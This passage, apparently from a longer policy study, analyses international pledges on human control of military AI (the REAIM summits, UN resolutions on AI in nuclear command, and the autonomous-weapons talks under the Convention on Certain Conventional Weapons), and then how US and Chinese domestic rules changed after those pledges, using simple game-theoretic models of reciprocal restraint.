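Brekelmans's own remarks only loosely fit the label of a prisoner's dilemma. He said that the speed of Russia and China made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, and that the two went "hand-in-hand". In that dilemma, a state would have to choose between restraint and advantage, and would choose advantage. The position of Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, the head of Spain's armed forces, was further still from the dilemma. In a speech printed in Revista Española de Defensa's *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), he called the "human in the loop" a "non-negotiable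 legal and moral requirement". If he meant it, Spain practises unilateral restraint and does not need a promise from anyone. But he explained the term as people remaining "ultimately accountable", which is looser than its usual meaning.

The label also doesn't easily explain why a government would refuse to sign. Suppose that signing would raise from 40 to 50 per cent the chance that the rival holds back. With the scores used earlier, a state that intends to automate would expect 2.5 instead of 2.2, so if signing has little downside, it should sign and automate anyway.

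Refusing to sign makes sense if a state would be penalised for breaking the promise. With a penalty of 2 points for cheating on a rival that keeps its word, the same state would expect only 1.5 points after signing, whether it then automated or held back. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, gave some support to this explanation when she told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, although the text was not binding. A government might equally refuse because it expected its signature to change nobody's behaviour and saw a small political disadvantage in signing. Jin's remark that both powers found the declaration of limited value fits this second explanation better.

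Ukraine's endorsement of the Pathways is the most telling. Ukraine is using large numbers of drones against a larger enemy and has more reason than any other endorser to fear a rule that would slow it down, but its government evidently found no such rule in the text.

### Who signed together

A reciprocal pledge works through what rivals believe about each other, so whether rivals both endorse it matters more than how many countries do. Rivals rarely appear together on the Spanish list, which includes Ukraine but not Russia, South Korea but not North Korea, Pakistan but not India, Armenia but not Azerbaijan, Morocco but not Algeria, and Japan and the Philippines but not China.

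Greece and Turkey are the main exception. They are allies but dispute waters and airspace in the Aegean, and both endorsed the Pathways, as did Cyprus. If each had promised that an officer would approve every strike, its promise could have reassured the other, but the Pathways would let both automate their strikes.

Critics of the summits can point out that membership has shrunk and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel, which include the leading military developers of AI, have not endorsed the latest text. RSIS answers that the process began with middle powers and that their leadership can sustain it. Middle powers can certainly keep a forum running, but that does not by itself assure Estonia that Russia will keep its officers in control of military force.

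### What the summits may still do

The best argument for the summits is that they can help states that have not yet formed a view on military AI. When the UN Secretary-General asked for views on the subject in 2025, only 31 member states replied, compared with 73 for a similar request on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues suggest that many governments have no developed position on military AI as a whole. A list of questions about testing, training and chains of command is useful to a defence ministry that has just bought its first targeting software.

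Kenya hosted regional consultations for Africa in 2024 and 2025, and UNIDIR (2026) collected national policies and views from consultations in several regions. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN's human rights office also launched voluntary guidelines for companies. UNIDIR has advised all three host governments, so it is not a neutral judge of the results. It does not name any government that changed a rule or gave up a system because of a summit, though some may have done so quietly.

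The summits only partly created a shared vocabulary. The central terms have shifted from "oversight" to "control over the use of force" and then to support for human judgement, and no text defines them. Only the idea that people remain responsible runs through all three. In Seoul the endorsers agreed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", but a UN expert group that included the United States, China and Russia had already agreed in 2019 that accountability could not be transferred to machines. The summits extended that principle beyond weapons to the software that advises commanders. This is a modest but real gain, because such software can shape an attack long before anyone fires.

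When the A Coruña summit ended, nobody had announced a fourth. The Global Commission had proposed a yearly meeting that might later move into the UN system. RSIS wanted any future summit to work on putting safeguards into practice instead of producing documents. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the process was "at an inflection point" and asked for it to be coherent with the growing work at the United Nations.

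The hosts had already begun taking the issue to the UN. Alberto Ucelay, a senior Spanish diplomat, asked at the closing ceremony that the summit's conclusions enter the UN's open debates, and the Netherlands and South Korea had sponsored General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. China, which called for a UN role while in A Coruña, neither opposed nor abstained on the second resolution. The United States voted against it.

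## United Nations votes and treaty talks on human control

The summit texts applied only to governments that chose to endorse them. Two other forums could in principle set a rule for all governments. The United Nations General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, can adopt a resolution by majority, but its resolutions on weapons are not legally binding. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, can produce binding law. Its members decide by consensus, however, so a single government can block a text.

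### The nuclear resolution of 2025

In July 2025 Mexico began consulting other governments on a resolution about AI in nuclear command and control. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), with 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and invited them to explain voluntarily how they put those policies into practice.

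The resolution goes well beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only the decision to launch. Software that judges whether a missile warning is real belongs to the command system, so under the resolution people would have to control or at least oversee it. The wording on initiating decisions would also make it harder for a government to justify a machine that acts on targets chosen in peacetime. But the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight", and Mexico assured delegates that it was proposing no new mechanism.

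None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Most had already taken a public position close to the Assembly's, and Russia moved closer to it the following year.

| State | Its own position on human control | Vote on 80/23 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Promised it for informing and executing launch decisions (2022) and for the decision itself (2024) | Against |
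| Britain and France | Promised it for informing and executing launch decisions (2022) | Against |
| Russia | Called it an important constraint (2024); promised decisive human involvement (2026) | Against |
| Israel and North Korea | No public promise | Against |
| China | Promised it for the launch decision (2024) | Abstained |
| India | States that nuclear decisions will remain under human control | Abstained |
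| Pakistan | Supports the principle | Abstained |

China might have had a substantive reason to withhold support, since the resolution covered parts of its nuclear system about which it had made no promises. Britain and France had no such reason, because their 2022 formula has almost the same scope as the resolution, and the Assembly quoted it in the preamble.

According to Mennesson and Harjani, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Several other governments shared this concern but did not vote against the draft. Australia, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, told the committee that it wanted more balance and then supported the draft (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*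 (2025), Switzerland says it voted in favour although the text could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and Japan says it abstained because of the need for balance.

Mennesson and Harjani have a better explanation for the votes. They think the nuclear powers were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. A government can interpret, narrow or drop a promise it makes on its own, but it loses some of that freedom once 118 others have adopted a version and put the subject on next year's agenda. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original draft's ambition and that the nuclear powers had still not supported the resolution. Softer wording may not win over governments that object to the forum.

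Russia explained its vote more fully than the others. Its delegate called the resolution premature because governments had no common definition of AI or of human control, and he wanted states with nuclear weapons to discuss the matter first. He was right about the definitions, and the same criticism applies to the Lima statement. But the Assembly had also asked governments to develop common understandings, so Russia was voting against an attempt to develop the definitions it said were missing. Pakistan argued that the text overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how much the nuclear powers disclose.

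Rivals can learn little from these votes, because a government would have voted against the resolution whether it secretly planned to automate its launch decision or only disliked discussing its nuclear forces at the United Nations. Rivals would have learned more from the published policies. For example, Washington could have compared a detailed Chinese policy with later evidence.

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026. In that session's disarmament debate, an Indian delegate endorsed the principle that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This was the same narrow pledge made in Lima, and India had abstained on the wider one a year earlier.

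### A resolution to keep talking

The Netherlands and South Korea, the first two hosts of the REAIM summits, sponsored a separate pair of resolutions on military AI outside the nuclear field. Resolution 79/239, of December 2024, led the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. His report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), summarises them "without prejudice to their individual positions", so no government committed itself by replying.

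Its successor, Resolution 80/58, passed on the same day as the nuclear resolution. The sponsors' main new proposal was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026, according to UN Transcripts. The United Nations reported a vote of 167 to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against.

The three days of talks had no power to decide anything and would not have obliged any of the five governments to change a weapon. The American delegation objected to where the talks might lead, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association. That fear makes more sense as a reason to stop a process early than as an objection to the meeting itself, since a government that expects to refuse the final rule may find it easier to refuse the first meeting.

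### Talks that one government can stop

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The parties adopt rules in separate protocols, which each state can accept or decline. A group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapon systems under the convention for about a decade.

Under the consensus rule, any government can block a text, so drafters tend to write what the most reluctant one will accept. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames years of stalemate on states that used the rule to block progress. But consensus also gives the military powers a reason to stay in the talks, which helps a reciprocal pledge because a promise that excludes a state's main rival does nothing to reassure that state.

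In September 2026, the experts finished their last session before the conference. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported doubts in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the participants would agree on rules. They did reach consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal force, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

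Drafts that the group's chair circulated in 2024 and 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Whether to require judgement or control is an old dispute. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise before activating a weapon. "Control" suggests that someone can still influence the weapon afterwards. "Context-appropriate" weakens both requirements and leaves the same loophole as the A Coruña text.

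Governments brought very different aims to the talks:

- The United States and Russia opposed a legally binding agreement, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.
- Israel has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and it voted against both of the Assembly's 2025 resolutions on military AI.
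- China has favoured a ban since 2018, but on a narrow definition. In a paper submitted that year, it described the weapons in question as impossible to stop once started and able to evolve by themselves. Few armies would want such a weapon.
- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Belgium is the only NATO member among them.

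In October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, for a resolution on autonomous weapons that the International Committee of the Red Cross described as a call to negotiate an instrument. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the result in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a single state's objection could still block negotiations there.

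### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on the 21st. Human Rights Watch and its allies had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Anews reported that the experts will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

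The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Beatrice Fihn, a campaigner for international law, saw it as a delay, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both descriptions can be true. After years of discussion, the parties have agreed to draft something, which Russia or the United States could have prevented. But either country can still reject a binding instrument in 2028, for the same reasons and under the same rule.

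The conference's Swiss president expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. This distinction could matter more to a frightened government than the treaty's legal form. The harbour's interceptors shoot at drones, so the harbour could let them fire without an officer's approval, within the treaty's limits. The ban would mainly affect weapons that target people. Speed may matter less for those weapons than for missile defence, where competitive pressure is strongest.

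### What ratification would add

A binding rule would differ from the promises in the earlier cases in at least two ways. First, it would have effect inside the state. Governments usually need their legislature's consent to ratify, and ratification gives courts and military lawyers a rule to apply. The Convention's amended protocol on mines, for example, requires parties to provide criminal penalties for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of it. If a similar protocol required an officer to approve each strike on people, a soldier ordered to switch that step off would have a legal ground to refuse, which the Lima statement does not provide.

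The second difference is how long the commitments last. A president can abandon a political commitment by not repeating it, and the United States reversed its vote on autonomous weapons within a year of Trump's return. A party can also leave the Convention, but it must give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, its obligations last until the fighting stops.

When the harbour's prisoner's dilemma is repeated, states need less initial trust in each other if their arrangement is likely to last longer. If the weight on each future round is *w*, a state does better to keep human approval when it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above (1 − *w*)/(2*w*). With an informal promise that might not survive the next election, *w* could be 0.6 and the threshold one third. If a treaty raised *w* to 0.8, the threshold would fall to one eighth.

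That calculation assumes that each state sees a breach at once, but the Convention has no inspectors or other standing body that could investigate an army and make this likely. Its parties meet and report to one another. In November 2026, disagreements over procedure prevented them from even reviewing how members were implementing the existing rules, which Nakamitsu noted with disappointment.

### A binding rule without inspection

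A treaty can still deter a breach if being caught breaking it would be more embarrassing than being caught breaking an informal promise. Suppose automating alone is worth 4 points to a state before any penalty, and mutual restraint is worth 3. A state caught automating alone loses 1.5 points if it has broken a promise and 3 if it has broken a treaty. The table shows the expected value of automating alone at three chances of discovery.

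| Chance of discovery | After an informal promise | After a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| 50 per cent | 3.25 | 2.50 |
| 90 per cent | 2.65 | 1.30 |

If outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering a violation, the treaty is hardly better than the promise, and a state gains by breaking either. At 50 per cent, only the treaty makes restraint worth more to a state (3 points) than a violation when its rival does the same, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Even then, the state must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will keep human approval. At 90 per cent, both the promise and the treaty work. A binding treaty therefore matters most when the chance of discovery is moderate. Ways of raising that chance depend on what records or inspections could show about a human decision.

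The chance that a violation is exposed may also differ between the two sides. A secret order to remove approving officers might have an even chance of coming out in a country with a free press, independent courts and a parliament that questions its generals, but only one chance in ten in a closed state. The treaty would then restrain the open state, while its rival would still be better off cheating. If the open state's government understands this, it has a good reason not to ratify, although it would gladly have kept human approval if its rival did too. An informal promise is less uneven because it restrains neither side very much, and a government can drop it quickly if its suspicions grow.

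Russia's neighbours faced a similar problem with landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, but Russia never did. After Russia used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, all five governments decided in 2025 to leave the treaty and gave the required six months' notice. The treaty had made it harder for them to change policy, but their fear of facing an army that had made no such promise outweighed this. A state that fears Russian drones would probably judge a ban on autonomous weapons similarly.

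The landmine treaty binds its members whoever the enemy is. Under the 1980 Convention, a protocol's rules generally apply only between states that have accepted them. If Russia stayed outside a protocol on autonomous weapons, Estonia could ratify it and still lawfully use autonomous weapons against Russian forces without following its rules, unless Russia declared that it accepted the rules and applied them. Ratification would therefore be easy for Estonia but would barely restrain it, because Russia is the enemy for which Estonia buys weapons and trains crews.

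If Russia did ratify the treaty, Russia and Estonia would owe each other the same restraint. Estonia's government would then have to decide how far to trust a legally binding promise when no Estonian could enter Russian command posts to check whether it was being kept.

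## What the United States and China did at home after the pledges

Any treaty on autonomous weapons is at least two years away, so for now we can only judge what promises achieve by how governments behave under informal ones. Since the Lima statement of November 2024, the United States has rewritten several of its rules on military AI and begun to reorganise its forces around autonomous weapons. A pledge could have caused each change, slowed it or made no difference. Some cases are clear from the dates, because a pledge can hardly have caused a rule that came before it. For others, officials' stated reasons are useful evidence, although officials choose reasons that suit them.

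### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It still chiefly requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force and senior review of most autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it revised the directive because technology and the world had changed, and because the department's schedule called for reissuing it. An official who briefed reporters called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

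The directive exempts some weapons from senior review. One exemption, dating from 2012, covers supervised systems that defend a base or ship against a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defenders can handle one by one. These systems may not select people as targets. If twelve drones converged on a harbour, for example, an American crew could let its interceptors fire without human approval while an officer watched and could intervene. The Pentagon had therefore relaxed the need for human approval where waiting does the most harm, long before any rival made a pledge about it.

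The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. A provision catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, would require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any waiver and give the reasons for it and its expected duration. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

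American restraint has long depended partly on what rivals do. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that some senior defence leaders have said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do so. A credible Chinese promise could in theory have removed that reason to automate, but China had made no promise to the United States about conventional weapons when the Pentagon revised the directive. The directive probably influenced Washington's international commitments instead, because the US Political Declaration three weeks later included similar ideas about testing and senior review.

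### What Trump's memorandum replaced

On 24 October 2024, Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security. A framework issued with it listed uses of AI that were off limits to agencies. Most of the list protected civil rights. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Two items concerned military force:

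- Agencies could not use AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use.
- They could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

The nuclear item repeated American policy from 2022 and came three weeks before Lima. It might have been meant to help the negotiation with China, but it cannot have been a response to China's promise. In December 2024, after Lima, Congress added the statement on "positive human actions" to the defence authorisation act for 2025, but the statement concerned carrying out a launch order, which the Lima clause did not cover.

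Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The associated guidance almost certainly includes the framework and its list. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* gives two reasons, neither concerning nuclear weapons: "ideological mandates" that slowed adoption and a dangerous dependence on single suppliers.

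| Rule | Source | Position on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Directive 3000.09 | In force, with a revision overdue |
| Senior officials review autonomous weapons before development and fielding | Directive 3000.09 | In force, with exemptions and waivers |
| AI may not replace the human in informing and executing nuclear decisions | Framework under NSM-25 | Gone as a prohibition, though the administration had restated the principle as policy in May 2026 |
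| AI should not compromise "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear orders | Defence authorisation act for 2025 | In force as a statement of policy, without a penalty |
| No AI casualty estimates without testing and trained oversight | Framework under NSM-25 | Gone |

The nuclear principle survived because the United States had written it down in more than one place. The rule on casualty estimates, the one that affected everyday targeting, appeared in only one of the texts above.

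The new memorandum puts little in their place. Trump ordered that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which either a person or another program could do. Commanders remain accountable, but the sentence on their accountability refers to obligations on free speech, bias and surveillance, not to the use of force. The word "human" appears only once, in a complaint that competitors use autonomous technology with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". An annex due within 90 days may contain stricter rules, including nuclear ones, but it could not reassure a rival because it will be classified.

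Trump signed the memorandum three weeks after he left Beijing, where the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In it, he accused unnamed competitors of neglecting human oversight and ordered faster adoption of AI. The accusation matters for reciprocity because he could instead have cited China's public support for human control as a reason to keep American rules consistent with China's position.

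He also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No revision had appeared in public by 2 December. A June article in Small Wars Journal (2026) speculated that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal and lower-risk uses while keeping "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems". But for lethal weapons the directive requires only appropriate human judgement, not a human in the loop. A revision could keep that wording and still permit much more autonomy, because officials decide what is appropriate.

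### Doctrine and practice

In April 2026 the American armed forces approved a new edition of their doctrine on choosing targets but did not release it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV published its account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require American forces to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

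The passage is close to a textbook statement of competitive pressure. It is a forecast, not an order to build anything, and the same document refers to "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. But "critical" is as open to interpretation as "major" was after Shenzhen.

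The Pentagon announced new software for battle management and targeting on the day of Bloomberg's report. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), presents the project as a key part of the department's AI strategy. The department's chief AI officer promised that the software would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". Such software leaves an officer in place but changes what she has time to question, and none of the pledges between Washington and Beijing clearly limits it.

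Written rules also show little about what engineers do. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results:

- Four officials said the requirements for their projects did not align with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from 2021.
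- Six had identified risks in using the projects in operations.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment.

Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage, so the auditors did not find general disregard. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300. But the tenets cover testing and monitoring, much as the Political Declaration does, and an army should want those whatever its enemies do. If the Pentagon neglects them, the likely reason is haste or a shortage of staff. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the others.

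### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Six days after Xi's visit to the White House, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico. The command, led by a four-star commander, would have powers like those of an armed service and would work to spread drones and robots through all the forces. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He drew this lesson from Ukraine, where armies keep adapting their drones as conditions change.

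The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, but Hegseth has set up a one-year team, Project Agincourt, to design it. In October, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the command as still "a concept" in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). It said the president could create the command under existing law but might need Congress for the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants. On 30 November, 11 days after the Shenzhen meeting, the team's leaders set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for the Pentagon to propose a commander to Trump and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach its initial capability. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth can delegate whatever authority he already has if Congress passes no law.

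Funding is further along than the organisation. The Pentagon asked for about $54 billion in the 2027 budget for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly 240 times the $226 million the group had received before, according to Inside Government Contracts. All drone and counter-drone requests totalled nearly $74 billion.

Hegseth told a House committee in April that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command", meaning one inside an existing command. By September, after two intervening summits with China, he wanted a full command. U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a separate, smaller command that covers one region.

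None of this directly shows that people will approve fewer strikes. Pilots fly many drones remotely and choose every target, and a command that bought only those drones could expand without reducing human approval of strikes. But keeping a pilot for each drone is expensive when a force has large numbers of cheap ones, and jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone. A force that invests heavily in numbers will sooner or later want some of its drones to finish attacks without a pilot.

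Hegseth also commissioned Project Meridian, a study of future warfare due in January 2027. Elon Musk, the former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey lead it, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Luckey founded Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, so he has a commercial interest in what the study concludes.

### A supplier that held back

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tried to impose a limit that the government had not. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use the models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to any lawful use and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products might endanger military systems. *The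 Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the dispute as part of a wider confusion over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

By 1 October, a federal appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on the page of C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reported that Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case.

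Trump's June memorandum made the government's position a general rule. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no supplier may be able to block or degrade a military AI system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely see the clause as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

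The US government has a serious argument against giving companies a veto over military use. If a company can switch off a weapon or block its use, soldiers depend on the judgement of people nobody elected, and the supplier might withdraw in the middle of a war. A government can reject a private veto and still keep human control through its own rules. But the Pentagon would not accept a contractual limit close to the one it told Bloomberg it already followed.

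Suppliers also face competitive pressure. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. If one company refuses a use, it loses business to the others and the use goes ahead anyway. One supplier's refusal could therefore delay the armed forces only while its product was clearly better than the alternatives. A joint promise by all the suppliers would be harder to get around, though the June memorandum gives the government a way to punish the companies that made it.

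### Congress and a legal minimum

Some members of Congress want to write human control into law. The Senate's defence bill of June 2026 would require human judgement but does not detail what that would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm".

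In April, *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued on military grounds for a law requiring a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. It accepts that autonomy is valuable for processing data, speeding up command and fighting without communications, but argues that the same features create risks large enough to reduce military effectiveness. If that is right, the law would benefit the United States whatever China does, and no pledge is needed. But if it is wrong about fast engagements such as missile defence, the law would leave American crews in the position of the harbour's officer.

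The politics have shifted in favour of such a law. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and Adam Smith and Jack Reed are in line to chair the two armed services committees from January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A law passed for these reasons would result more from the election than from China's pledge.

### What outsiders know about China

China has called for human control since before it made any pledge to the United States. In a December 2021 position paper submitted to the weapons talks in Geneva, its government urged countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage, and to keep relevant weapon systems under human control so that people could halt them at any time. The phrase "prudent and responsible" also appeared three years later in the sentence on military AI at Lima.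 China may well have supplied it. If so, the two countries restated an existing Chinese position on military AI at Lima, just as they restated an existing American position on nuclear weapons.

The 2025 white paper on arms control kept the same line. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a meeting in Geneva that military AI raised the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control, The Straits Times reported. Trump replaced NSM-25 that same month, and China did not use the change as a reason to loosen its own language. That consistency might reflect restraint, or it might be a sign that the language limits little, since the 2021 paper applies only to "relevant" weapons and the government has never published a list of them.

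China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, took a different tone in September. He wrote in a government outlet that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. His example was the AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Chen runs an intelligence ministry and does not set doctrine for the People's Liberation Army, and AI could play a key role even if an officer approved every strike. The article is useful mainly because it shows that he judged AI's importance by what American forces had done in Iran.

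There is little evidence about China's army itself. Chinese military writers call their goal "intelligentised" warfare. In September 2025 China paraded uncrewed combat aircraft and underwater drones through Beijing, which showed that it has the airframes and hulls but not who authorises an attack. China has published no known equivalent of Directive 3000.09, and no auditor reports to an opposition party on how many projects ignore the rules. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun writes that the Lima consensus drew a clear red line on AI in nuclear matters. He does not name a Chinese system that changed because of it, and he advises the two countries to build on principles they already share rather than rush into military talks.

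Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, has written that junior Chinese officers have little freedom to act in dealings with Americans until the top leadership decides. One guess is that a party that controls its officers this closely would also dislike handing decisions to software, so China would want human control for its own reasons. The opposite guess is that the party would prefer software, because a program does not hesitate or defect.

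The imbalance in information affects each side's willingness to hold back. Suppose a Chinese analyst initially thinks Washington is equally likely to keep human approval or drop it. After reading about the American targeting doctrine, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a government planning to automate would write such a passage, and a 40 per cent chance that one planning to keep human approval would. Her estimate that Washington will keep it falls from one half to one third, below the threshold in the simple assurance game. An American analyst sees no Chinese doctrine, but Beijing would publish nothing in either case, so the American's estimate does not change. In this example the more open government frightens its rival more, even if both have the same plans.

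### Caused, slowed or ignored

| American step | Date | Nearest pledge or summit | Reason that officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Political Declaration, three weeks later | New technology, changes in the world, the reissue schedule |
| Ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions | October 2024 | Lima, three weeks later | Continued the 2022 policy |
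| New targeting doctrine | April 2026 | Beijing, the following month | Speed of war and adversaries' AI |
| June memorandum | 5 June 2026 | Beijing, three weeks earlier | Faster adoption, competitors' conduct |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | 30 September 2026 | Washington, six days earlier | Pace of war, lessons from Ukraine |
| Deadlines for the command | 30 November 2026 | Shenzhen, 11 days earlier | Urgency |

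The strictest American rules came before the pledges, and later steps towards autonomy went ahead without any visible reference to the pledges. When American officials justified their decisions by pointing abroad, they cited rivals' weapons and habits, as Chen did on the Chinese side. Officials who want larger budgets gain from describing a dangerous rival, but an official who wanted to keep a safeguard would have gained just as much from quoting the rival's promise, and none is known to have done so.

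A defender of the pledges could cite one pattern. The principle of human control over nuclear launch, which Lima covered, survived both a change of president and the end of NSM-25. Meanwhile, the United States moved towards autonomy in conventional weapons, which no bilateral pledge covered until Shenzhen. The record would look like this if promises worked, but also if no government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, with or without a promise. The American rule on nuclear launch predated Lima, which fits the second explanation.

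The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 may provide better evidence for choosing between the two explanations. The Pentagon missed the September deadline while American officials were negotiating with China about AI. The talks may have slowed the revision, or the Pentagon may have been busy designing a new command. If the new text contains a rule close to Bessent's words about major military operations, absent from the 2023 version, the Shenzhen understanding would be the obvious source. If it loosens the requirement for human judgement and cites China's programmes as the reason, the understanding will have failed its first test. A directive that repeats the 2023 wording would not favour either explanation.

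### What a rival's behaviour does to public support

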